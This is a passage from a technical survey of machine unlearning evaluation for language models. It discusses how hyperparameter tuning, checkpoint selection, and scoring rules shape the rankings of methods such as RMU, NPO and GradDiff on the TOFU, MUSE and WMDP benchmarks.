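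Mixing also doesn't remove the effect of tuning. Wang and colleagues used a retain-loss weight of 2 for GradDiff, which gave a forget-set score of 0.34 after mixing. Their tuning results include a weight of 4, which gave 0.09 with retention just above the floor. That version would have ranked ahead of all six methods in the main comparison.

When a method's frontier is available, researchers can answer the same question by reading the frontier at a stated minimum utility, using models the method produced. Mixing is more useful when they have only one released version of each method and lack the resources to train others.

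## Tuning effort and checkpoint selection

Every table row and trade-off curve depends on which versions of a method experimenters train. Nearly every method has a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Most also have a retain weight, the $\lambda$ that balances the retain loss against the forget loss. Many have further settings, such as $\beta$ in NPO or the size of the random target in RMU. Experimenters must also decide how long to train and which version to report, and all these choices can reverse a ranking of methods.

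### How much the settings matter

Two unlearning methods can swap rank when the learning rate changes, even when both use the same settings. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that penalizes drift on the retain set. They ran both methods with identical settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, and scored each by its average performance on retained material minus its average performance on forgotten material. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin.

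When the team tuned each method separately, the best learning rates were far apart. These are the choices for six of the nine methods (the paper calls GradDiff "GADiff" and IdkNLL "IDK"):

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GradAscent | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| GradDiff | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| KL Min | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| RMU | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| IdkNLL | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

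On LLaVA, the highest learning rate is 200 times the lowest, so no single rate would suit every method. A small increase in the rate can also have an abrupt effect. When the team used IdkNLL to make the Qwen model forget certain fruits, rates up to 0.0001 left its accuracy on them almost unchanged after eight passes through the data, but a rate of 0.0002 worked. Anyone who stopped searching at 0.0001 would have wrongly concluded that the method fails.

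These runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights and usually needs higher learning rates. Chew and colleagues also think tuning matters more for image models because unlearning is harder there. But for text models, Wang and colleagues report that proper tuning can also greatly improve earlier methods, including variants of gradient ascent.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, found that the effect of a drift penalty depends on the test. Their method, HGU, identifies the neurons most responsible for unsupported statements in a model's output and trains small gates to weaken them, while the penalty protects the model's other behaviour. They compared the full method with a version that sets the penalty's weight to zero. The TOFU score is the average of forgetting and utility, and the last two rows come from a test that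 removes knowledge of physics, law or economics.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 authors removed | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| TOFU, 20 authors removed | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Accuracy on retained questions (%) | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 57.6 | 56.8 |

Both TOFU gains are larger than the variation between random seeds that the team reports for the full method (standard deviations of about 0.005 and 0.004). Someone tuning on TOFU alone would therefore remove the penalty, but would probably keep it if they also cared about the last two rows. Zhang and colleagues have not released their code, which makes these figures harder to check.

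The right value for a setting can also depend on the text to be forgotten. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) introduces ATWU, which learns to apply the forget loss mainly to tokens that carry the unwanted information. A budget $\rho$ sets the share of tokens to select. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the last two of ten words state the genre, so a budget of about 0.2 would suit this sentence. A larger budget would also force the method to suppress ordinary words. ATWU's proof guarantees a clean selection only if $\rho$ is no larger than the true share of tokens that carry the unwanted information, which a developer does not know in advance.

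### What counts as a fair comparison

"Fair" can mean that all methods get the same settings, the same number of trials, or the same amount of compute.

Using the same settings for every method takes little tuning effort and is easy to reproduce. Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks and classed five of them as doing this. The result then depends partly on which methods work well with the chosen settings. A method can lose because the shared learning rate barely changes the model or badly damages it, and neither outcome is much evidence of how the method would perform when properly tuned.

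Giving each method the same number of trials avoids this problem only if the trials cover the right range. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of the eight methods that involve training. For NPO, RMU and one other method, they also tried three values of a method-specific setting. They varied one setting at a time, so each method had only four to six distinct configurations. They tested the method-specific settings at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but RMU's final rate was five times as high. The best value at one rate may not be the best at another.

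In 12 of the 16 learning-rate searches (eight methods on two models), the chosen rate was the highest or lowest tested, so a better one may lie outside the range. For KL Min, the search on Qwen stopped at 0.00002, and the chosen version lost only about 3% of its performance on the forgotten material. On LLaVA, the search went up to 0.00005, and the chosen version lost 45% on questions with images and 71% on questions without them. The paper calls KL Min's behaviour "inconsistent", but the narrower search on Qwen might explain at least part of the difference.

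A fixed number of trials also covers a smaller share of the possible combinations when a method has more settings. With three values each for the learning rate, retain weight and $\beta$, 27 trials cover every combination for NPO. Combining NPO with ATWU adds three settings, the budget and two penalty weights, which makes $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and 27 trials cover less than 4% of them.

Equal compute would account for some trials taking longer than others. On TOFU's largest task, one HGU run takes 2.80 hours on an eight-GPU machine: 2.10 to find the neurons, 0.31 to train the gates and 0.39 for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues matched the baselines' training steps, batch size and learning-rate scale, but matching steps leaves out the 2.10 hours spent finding neurons. Counting trials could instead overstate the compute used. Trials that differ only in the drift penalty can reuse the same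 neurons, so each extra one should take about 0.70 hours.

Even when methods get equal compute in the final experiment, the comparison leaves out earlier work. An established method's default settings reflect a search by its inventors, and a new method has usually been through many uncounted development runs. Zhang and colleagues disclose some of this work. Their whole project used about 1.4 times the compute they report for reproducing the results, with the extra going to baseline alignment, tuning and preliminary studies. They also took some baseline scores from earlier papers, so those baselines had whatever tuning the earlier researchers gave them.

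Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is probably the most practical standard, provided that experimenters extend any search range whose best value lies at the edge. Reporting compute as well would show how much each method used to reach its result.

### The search behind the TOFU ranking

Dorna and colleagues chose equal trials for their comparison of eight methods on TOFU. They state that each method had 27, but the settings they list do not always give that number:

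| | Learning rates | Other settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 5 values, 0.00001 to 0.00005 | retain weight (4) | 20 |
| NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO | 3 values, 0.00001 to 0.00005 | retain weight (3), $\beta$ (3) | 27 |
| RMU | 3 values, 0.00001 to 0.00005 | target size (3), layer (3) | 27 |
| SimNPO | 3 values, 0.00001 to 0.00005 | $\beta$ (2), $\delta$ (2), a second "$\delta$" (2) | 24 |
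| UNDIAL | 3 values, 0.00001 to 0.0003 | retain weight (3), $\beta$ (3) | 27 |

The second $\delta$ for SimNPO is presumably a misprint for another setting. The lists may also omit some runs. If they are complete, the team trained 199 versions rather than 216.

The missing trials probably matter little. If all of a method's settings were equally good, the best of 27 trials would by chance score only about 0.13 standard deviations higher than the best of 20, on average. The choice of ranges is a bigger concern. For example, RMU's list does not include the retain weight, and the reported RMU model lost 39% of its utility. A heavier retain loss might have prevented some of that.

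The range of learning rates tried for IdkNLL may have been too narrow. The method produced very little forgetting, and its highest rate was 0.00005, a quarter of the rate that Chew and colleagues needed on their image models. Their use of LoRA could explain why they needed a higher rate. IdkNLL may also have scored badly because it trains the model to refuse, which doesn't necessarily make the true answer less probable. A few runs at higher rates would help distinguish these explanations.

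The selection rule had a larger effect. The team chose each method's version $i^*$ by the harmonic mean (HM) of memorization $m$ and utility $u$, and added privacy $p$ only for the ranking:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \text{HM}(m_i, u_i), \qquad \text{final score} = \text{HM}(m_{i^*}, p_{i^*}, u_{i^*})$$

The selection rule therefore rewards over-forgetting, and the final score then penalizes it through $p$. Consider two invented versions of one method:

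| | Memorization | Utility | Privacy | Selection score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Harsh | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The rule selects the harsh version, so the method gets a final score of 0.06. The gentle version would have scored 0.54, slightly above SimNPO's winning 0.53.

SimNPO may have benefited from this mismatch. Its reported version had a selection score of 0.49, so none of its other trials can have scored higher, and evidently none forgot much more at a similar level of utility. A version that did would have been selected instead, and SimNPO's privacy score might then have dropped as far as NPO's. A wider search could therefore have moved SimNPO out of first place.

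Others could test this on the released models by selecting each method's best version under the three-part score. This would show how well each method performs when the best stopping point is known, but not how well it would perform for a developer without a retrained model.

### Selection leakage

Selection leakage occurs when researchers choose among trained versions of a model using information that should be reserved for the final test, or that a developer would not have. It makes a method look better than it would be in practice. The leak can involve the forget set, the reported metric or a retrained model, and these cases need different remedies.

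Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate on TOFU and MUSE, even though it resembles the mistake of tuning on test data. Ordinary machine learning keeps test data separate because the model has to perform well on new examples. In unlearning, the forget set is the material the developer wants to remove, so the developer can keep checking and adjusting the model until that material is gone.

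This argument works best when the target is an exact text. Chew and colleagues accept it for passwords and credit card numbers, but not for concepts. A model may fail to recognize Tokyo Tower in the photographs used for unlearning but still recognize it from another angle. In their experiments, the gap between training and test examples was much larger for questions with images than for text alone. A model can also retain a fact from text and reveal it when the wording changes, so a developer who tunes on one set of questions should test on another. The argument also doesn't apply to the retain set, which is only a sample of everything the model should keep.

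Tuning on the reported metric is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues use extraction strength, measured after mixing, both to find good settings and to compare methods. Dorna and colleagues' ranking that leaves out privacy uses the same score that selected the versions. The best score is then partly luck. It may also reflect a weakness in the metric, since a search over many versions will favour any that improve the score without removing the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has this problem to some degree, and they leave open whether selection and ranking need separate metrics.

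Tuning an unlearning method with a retrained model uses information that developers would not have in practice, because a developer who could retrain the model could release that one instead of unlearning. Forget quality, PrivLeak and the privacy scores in the TOFU ranking all depend on a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving these metrics out of tuning, but their selection rule then had no way to detect over-forgetting. Reporting two versions of each method, one selected with the retrained model and one without, would show how much performance is lost when developers lack that model.

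### Tuning on a surrogate

A cheap surrogate, meaning a score that stands in for the final test, can keep the test data out of the tuning process. Chew and colleagues use performance on the training examples. For each concept, they divide the examples between training and testing in a ratio of 5 to 10, with different images and reworded questions in the two parts. They then take these steps:

1. They unlearn with each candidate setting and save a version after every pass through the training data.
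2. They score each version by its average performance on the retained training examples minus its average on the forgotten ones.
3. They take the best version for each of four subjects (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits) and choose the setting with the highest average score.
4. They evaluate the selected versions on the test examples.

The surrogate needs no retrained model or extra data. The team reused the chosen settings for two further sets of invented people and landmarks, so neither set influenced the choice.

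However, a version can do well on the training examples by overfitting to them. Chew and colleagues recommend a separate validation set when there are enough images, but they did not create one because they had only five training images per concept. The test score also uses the same formula as the surrogate, so the protocol protects against fitting the test examples but not against flaws in the formula.

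One such flaw is that subtraction can give an almost unchanged model and a badly damaged one the same score. On the Qwen test data, averaging the six published scores for each group gives:

| | Retained material | Forgotten material | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 73.0 | −1.5 |
| KL Min | 71.5 | 70.9 | 0.6 |
| GradAscent | 35.9 | 36.5 | −0.6 |

KL Min left the model almost unchanged, and GradAscent roughly halved its performance on everything, yet their scores differ by little more than one point. Requiring a minimum level of retained performance would exclude the GradAscent model before the comparison.

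Zhang and colleagues instead tune HGU's drift penalty on a small validation set. To check for overlap with the test data, they compare normalized prompts, answers and document identifiers, and report no exact matches. This check would miss paraphrases, such as two differently worded questions that test the same fact about a fictitious author.

### When to stop training

Training length is partly interchangeable with the learning rate, since a model can move equally far from its starting point in a few large steps or many small ones. A comparison that fixes the length therefore relies on the learning rate to control how much each method forgets. Dorna and colleagues' search does not vary the length, so it could miss versions that were close to the retrained model partway through a run.

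Saving checkpoints during training provides more candidates for little extra compute, because each one needs only another evaluation. Chew and colleagues trained for eight epochs and scored the model after each, so a method with four settings had 32 candidates and one with six had 48. MANU, which removes neurons instead of training the model, had four settings and apparently only four candidates. Counting only the settings would hide this advantage for the trained methods.

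The best stopping point also depends on how the model learned the material. Using identical NPO settings, Chew and colleagues found that knowledge added by fine-tuning mostly disappeared in the first pass, while knowledge from pre-training faded much more slowly. A training length tuned on TOFU could therefore be too short for pre-training knowledge, and one tuned on pre-training knowledge could cause over-forgetting on TOFU. Chew and colleagues chose a separate stopping point for each subject, so each average in their results can combine versions of the model trained for different lengths. A developer could do the same for each new request, because the choice uses only the training examples.

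That choice still does not show when the unlearned model has reached the retrained model's level. On TOFU, the extra fictitious authors that Dorna and colleagues generated for their privacy tests could provide an estimate of that level. The original model never trained on them, so its scores on questions about them show roughly how it handles authors it does not know. Training could stop when the unlearned model's scores on the forget set fall to the same level. The estimate would be less reliable outside a synthetic benchmark, where closely matched unseen examples are lacking.

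## Comparisons on hazardous knowledge

WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so the goal is to reduce accuracy to chance. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested CUT, the early form of RMU, on Zephyr-7B against three older methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD. CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and reduced the MMLU score by 1.5 points. SCRUB, the best of the older methods, lowered biology accuracy only to 45.2% and reduced the MMLU score by 4.8 points.

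The older methods were weak baselines. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) showed that a filter that screened the questions, without changing the model's weights, beat LLMU and SCRUB on nearly every WMDP measure. Later studies have tested RMU against stronger methods.

### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons, first released in October 2025 and since revised. They applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP's biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. They trained the model for 125 steps with each method and tuned each method's settings.

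Five of the methods are likelihood-reducing: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, and two variants of NPO with extra training against recovery (NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM). Four are representation-based: RMU, RMU+LAT, TAR and RR. RR (representation rerouting) turns the forget-set activations away from their original direction, whereas RMU pulls them towards a random vector. Fan and colleagues class the last three, IdkDPO, IDK+AP and ELM, as refusal-based. ELM trains the unlearned model to match the output of a reference model that is given a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons".

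On multiple-choice questions, NPO and RMU end with almost the same accuracy, 0.28 and 0.27, and the refusal-based methods forget less. Free answers separate the methods much more. These are the entailment scores, where lower means that fewer answers give away the correct one:

| | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 |
| Likelihood-reducing methods | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 |
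| RMU | 0.16 |
| IdkDPO | 0.24 |
| ELM | 0.38 |

The near-zero scores don't prove that the likelihood-reducing methods removed far more knowledge than RMU, because broken text also counts as forgetting and NPO in particular damages the model's ability to write. Suppose one model writes readable answers to 10% of the questions and another to 80%, and each reveals the fact in a fifth of its readable answers. They would score 0.02 and 0.16, although their readable answers reveal the fact equally often. Publishing the share of readable answers beside the entailment score would help separate forgetting from broken generation.

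The gap between NPO and RMU also nearly closes on a second model, Qwen2.5-14B. NPO's entailment score there is 0.28 and RMU's is 0.34, even though the NPO model could not solve a single arithmetic problem. NPO therefore does not always keep the forgotten material entirely out of a model's output.

### Testing the overall ranking

Fan and colleagues rank the twelve methods on forgetting and utility, then average the ranks. RMU comes first. SimNPO is the best of the likelihood-reducing methods, and IdkDPO is the best of the refusal-based ones. The first version of the paper averaged scores instead of ranks and found the same best method in each of the three families. It also called IdkDPO the best refusal-based method on free answers, which conflicts with IDK+AP's lower entailment score. IdkDPO is the best refusal-based method overall because IDK+AP loses so much utility that it comes last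 of the twelve.

Averaging ranks ignores how far apart the methods' scores are. The five likelihood-reducing methods score within 0.03 of one another on entailment but can occupy five different ranks, so a difference of 0.01 can lower a method's rank as much as the 0.09 gap between IDK+AP and RMU. A method's rank also depends on which other methods are compared. RMU can rank no higher than seventh on entailment, behind those five and IDK+AP, but it could be fifth if NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM were left out.

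When multiple-choice and free-answer tests get equal weight, NPO and RMU have the same average rank in the Qwen results, although RMU keeps almost twice as much utility and forgets practically the same amount. NPO has a forgetting score of 0.32 and RMU has 0.33, where lower is better, and their utility scores are 0.34 and 0.66. They tie because each method is first on one measure and second on the other, and average ranks ignore the size of the differences.

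The same figures can test whether RMU's lead over NPO depends on the weight given to free answers. Let $a$ be the share of free answers in the forgetting score and $b$ their share in the utility score. If the overall score is utility minus remaining knowledge, NPO's lead over RMU is

$$D = 0.10a - 0.575b - 0.07$$

NPO beats RMU only if free answers make up more than 70% of the forgetting score and no more than about 5% of the utility score. If free answers have the same weight in both scores ($a = b$), RMU wins at every weight. The result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is similar. With forgetting measured only by free answers and utility only by MMLU, RMU scores 0.44 and NPO scores between 0.43 and 0.46. Once multiple-choice accuracy makes up half of the forgetting score, RMU is ahead.

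Giving free answers more weight can therefore put NPO first only if the extra weight applies to forgetting and not to utility. That weighting would reward broken text as forgetting while ignoring the harm it does to utility. Giving written utility tests more weight might help IdkDPO, which stays close to the original model on them, but IdkDPO also reveals more than RMU in free answers.

### A second study with a different winner

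Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, removed the same kind of biology knowledge from the same Llama model. They trained eight methods on 1,600 forget-set passages and up to 1,600 from Wikitext, saved eight checkpoints of each, and reported the checkpoint with the best score. The score is

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

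where $W$ is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, $U$ is utility, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A score of 1 means chance accuracy with no loss of utility. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, a conversation test that requires written answers. MMLU and AGIEval, another set of multiple-choice exams, supply a quarter each. The last column below recalculates the score without MT-Bench, giving the two exams equal weight.

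| | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench | Score | Score without MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
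| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

GradDiff and TAR rank last with or without MT-Bench, but including it lowers their scores from respectable to near zero. Both models struggled to write fluently, as Che and colleagues also found when they read the output. RMU ranks second only when MT-Bench is left out. RR ranks first either way, but its lead over ELM depends on how heavily MT-Bench is weighted. On these rounded figures, ELM would overtake RR if MT-Bench made up more than about 56% of utility instead of 50%.

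ELM's high score also calls for caution because Che and colleagues measured forgetting only by multiple choice. ELM reaches chance there, but in Fan and colleagues' free-answer test it kept more than half of the original model's entailment score. The two results come from separately trained models, but they still give a reason to doubt that ELM's forgetting is as complete as the 0.24 suggests. RR has a stronger case than ELM as a rival to RMU, because it matches RMU's accuracy on the hazardous questions and does better on all three utility tests.

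### Removing knowledge without a retain set

RMU, RR and the other methods in these two studies had Wikitext to train on as a retain set. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, compared methods with and without such data on Zephyr-7B. Their own method, also called CALIBURN, trains only on the forget set. It is a form of gradient ascent that multiplies the gradient for each token by

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1-p)^\beta}$$

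where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives the token. At $\beta = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.98, while one with a probability of 0.1 gets about 0.02. Training thus concentrates on the tokens that the model still predicts confidently. Unlike NPO, CALIBURN needs no comparison with the original model.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The team unlearned biology and cybersecurity separately, so each has its own MMLU score. WGA and SatImp are versions of gradient ascent that weight individual tokens.

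| | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| *With retain data* | | | | |
| RMU | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
| GradAscent, drift penalty | 62.8 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 59.8 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 63.2 | 57.7 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| *With contrasting answers* | | | | |
| FLAT | 25.6 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| *With the forget set only* | | | | |
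| RMU | 25.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| GradAscent | 24.7 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 48.8 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| WGA | 24.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 41.3 |
| SatImp | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 53.0 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.0 |

The two RMU rows show how much the method relies on its retain loss. RMU lowers MMLU by less than one point when it uses retain data. MMLU falls to chance without that data, so the low WMDP scores in that row are not evidence that the model lost hazardous knowledge in particular.

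Yang and colleagues count forgetting as successful if accuracy falls at least 80% as much as it does under RMU with retain data. A method passes their utility test if its MMLU accuracy falls by no more than 15%. Among methods without retain data, only CALIBURN passes both tests on biology, and only CALIBURN and SatImp pass both on cybersecurity. The MMLU criterion is lenient. If only accuracy above chance is counted, CALIBURN loses about 20% on biology and just over 15% on cybersecurity, so it would fail on both, and SatImp would no longer pass on cybersecurity. By the same measure, RMU with retain data loses about 3% on biology and 1% on cybersecurity.

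Yang and colleagues also rank methods by the fall in WMDP accuracy minus the fall in MMLU. On that measure, RMU with retain data beats CALIBURN 30.9 to 28.6 on biology and 16.8 to 10.2 on cybersecurity. CALIBURN avoids most of the collapse that occurs without retain data. But Wikitext and similar text are freely available, so few developers who want to remove knowledge of a hazardous field would have to accept CALIBURN's lower scores.

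The comparison may be unfair to some of the weaker methods. Yang and colleagues tried several settings for each method, but always trained only the layers that RMU's inventors chose for RMU. This choice may have made NPO less effective. NPO hardly changed the model's biology accuracy in their comparison, whereas in Fan and colleagues' study it brought that accuracy to 0.28, with a large loss on MMLU.

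### RMU against newer methods

RMU's results vary much less between teams. Its biology score after unlearning is 26% or 27% in the two Llama studies, 31.9% in Yang and colleagues' runs, and 28.0% in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). That paper also reports 28.6% on cybersecurity, close to Yang and colleagues' 26.9%. Adaptive RMU, a variant, scores 1.4 points worse on biology and 0.7 points better on cybersecurity, so it has no clear advantage.

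This consistency arises partly because Li and colleagues developed RMU for WMDP and tested it on Zephyr-7B, so later teams could start from settings that suit the benchmark. Yang and colleagues left RMU out of their experiments on other models because it requires choosing layers and they had no established configuration for those models.

Some newer methods nevertheless come close to RMU or reportedly beat it. *OFMU* (2025) reports "unlearning efficacy" (1 minus accuracy) on biology of 72.8% for its own method and 71.3% for RMU, which correspond to accuracies of 27.2% and 28.7%. The paper attributes the 1.5-point gap to knowledge that RMU leaves behind, but chance alone could produce about that much difference on a test of this size.

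The other two results concern cybersecurity on Zephyr-7B. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds an extra loss on the model's internal representations to existing methods. Added to SimNPO, it lowers accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 28.9% to 26.0%, with MMLU at 52.2%. RMU's published figures are 28.2% and 57.1%. The paper's harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU is 0.674 for the improved SimNPO and 0.677 for RMU. These nearly equal scores hide a trade-off, since the improved SimNPO is about two points lower than RMU on the hazardous questions but also about five points lower on MMLU.

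*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids that trade-off. Its method redirects the model's activations while the model runs, which lowers cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU only from 58.9% to 58.1%. These results are about as good as RMU's. But the weights stay the same, so anyone who has a copy of the model can switch the redirection off. The method therefore suits a company that serves the model from its own computers better than one that releases the weights.

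The forget set also affects these scores. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) replaced WMDP's expert-chosen texts with synthetic ones. A simple set that a language model wrote from a keyword gave comparable trade-off curves for cybersecurity with RMU on a Mistral model, but noticeably worse ones for biology with ELM. A comparison that changes both the method and the forget set therefore cannot isolate the effect of the method.

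### What accuracy near 25% means

An accuracy near 25% shows only that, in this test format, the model picks the right option about as often as a guesser. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so a guesser would usually score within 2.4 points of 25% on the first set and within 1.9 on the second. Most of the differences between the leading methods are no larger than these margins. Scores on smaller subsets are much less precise. *RepSelect* (2026) evaluates on only 95 held-out biology questions. It also reports the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, so its figures don't belong in the same ranking.

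A model without the knowledge might also score above 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models can answer some of the biology questions through shortcuts, without knowing the subject, and removed those questions, leaving 868. A model that got half of the 405 removed questions right and guessed on the 868 would score 33% overall. A method that lowers this model's score to 25% has suppressed test-taking skill along with any hazardous knowledge. RMU's 31.9% in Yang and colleagues' runs might therefore reflect less remaining knowledge than it appears to.

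A model can also score near chance on average but above it on a subset of the questions. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B on biology. The model scored 30.2% overall when the test compared only the four options' logits. It wrote its answer in the expected format on 37% of the questions, and its accuracy was 38.9% on those and 25.2% on the rest. RMU had disrupted the model on most of the questions, but some knowledge had survived on the others. The ELM version kept to the format on 94% of the questions and scored 30.4% on them, so its knowledge loss was more even.

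Four-option questions also don't show whether a model would decline to answer if it could. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and counted as the model's answer whichever option's full text had the highest probability. The original model picked the fifth option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. These results don't establish that the models can identify questions they can't answer. NPO lowers the probability of biological text, so any ordinary sentence might have been more probable than the four biological answers. The paper also reports that the NPO model often wrote gibberish.

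Cybersecurity accuracy has another problem because many of the questions have little to do with the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that reaches 25% on cybersecurity must therefore have suppressed knowledge that its training texts did not contain. That fits Li and colleagues' aim of removing a whole field, but broad damage to technical knowledge would produce the same score. A low cybersecurity score therefore needs to be checked against accuracy on harmless computing questions.

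Inferring a model's ability to do harm from its test score is even less certain. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They add that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because building a weapon also requires reasoning through a sequence of steps. They held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions and used them to check whether unlearning extends to more hazardous material. They report that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of supporting malicious use.

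That evidence supports WMDP as a measure of related knowledge, but the first half of their argument is weaker for an unlearned model than for one that never learned the subject. An unlearned model can also score 25% because its answer format is broken, or because it retains the knowledge but no longer ranks the right letter first. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to examine the model's written answers and try to recover the knowledge.

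## Whether rankings carry over between tasks

RMU ranks at or near the top of most comparisons on hazardous knowledge, but under some scoring rules it ranks near the bottom on TOFU's fictitious authors. A developer removing a novel or someone's address therefore can't assume that the best method on WMDP will also work best for that task. Few teams have run the same methods on private, copyrighted and hazardous material. Those that did usually also changed the model, the retain set and the target, so a change in ranking can have several causes.

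### Eight methods on news and novels

Lee and colleagues ran eight methods on both MUSE corpora, all with a learning rate of 0.00001. The table gives each method's word-overlap scores out of 100. "Verbatim" measures continuations of forget-set passages, "facts" measures answers to questions about those passages, and "utility" measures answers to questions about the retain set.

| | News: verbatim | News: facts | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: facts | Books: utility |
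|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| GradAscent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| GradAscent, drift penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
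| NPO, drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

In 2024 the team concluded that every method reduced the model's utility by between 24.2% and 100% relative to the retrained model. However, five of the 16 results in their own table show a smaller loss or none. On the books corpus, part of the loss predates unlearning, because the original model already scores 10% below the retrained one. But utility survived mainly where forgetting was incomplete. The task vector removed almost nothing from either corpus, and *Who's Harry Potter* left the model's knowledge of the novels' facts nearly intact, although its inventors designed it to remove those books.

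A different method comes closest to the retrained model in each of the four forgetting columns. GradDiff is closest on facts in the news, *Who's Harry Potter* on verbatim news, NPO with a drift penalty on facts in the books, and GradAscent with a drift penalty on verbatim text from the books. GradAscent's lead there is only one point, and none of the four rankings includes utility. Even so, GradDiff drops from first on news facts to joint last on book facts, which is too large a change to be noise.

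The same settings can also lead to opposite errors on different corpora. NPO with retain training leaves far too much factual knowledge of the news articles (54.6, against 33.1 for the retrained model) and far too little of the novels (0.0, against 28.9). Unequal training time is probably not the reason, because most runs on both corpora probably ended early. The team stopped each GradAscent or NPO run after the first pass that left utility below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if that never happened. The original model starts below that level on the books and only 0.2 above it on the news.

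Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and, in a separate test, made four removal requests one after another. GradAscent, NPO and their variants lost more utility in both cases. A ranking based on one small request may therefore change for a larger request or a series of them.

Later work revises part of the 2024 conclusion. GradAscent left no utility on the news articles in 2024, but when Shkabrii and colleagues tuned it on the same articles and base model, it kept 83% of utility while matching the retrained model's level of verbatim forgetting. The earlier collapse was therefore due more to the settings than to GradAscent itself. The 2024 conclusion still largely holds for factual questions, where even the tuned methods lost at least a third of their utility.

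RMU did worse than plain GradAscent on verbatim news, although it usually reduces utility only slightly on WMDP. PINT had the best average in that comparison, and its trade-off was the best or within 1% of the best in six of the eight settings. In the other two, at least one older method beat it by more than 1%.

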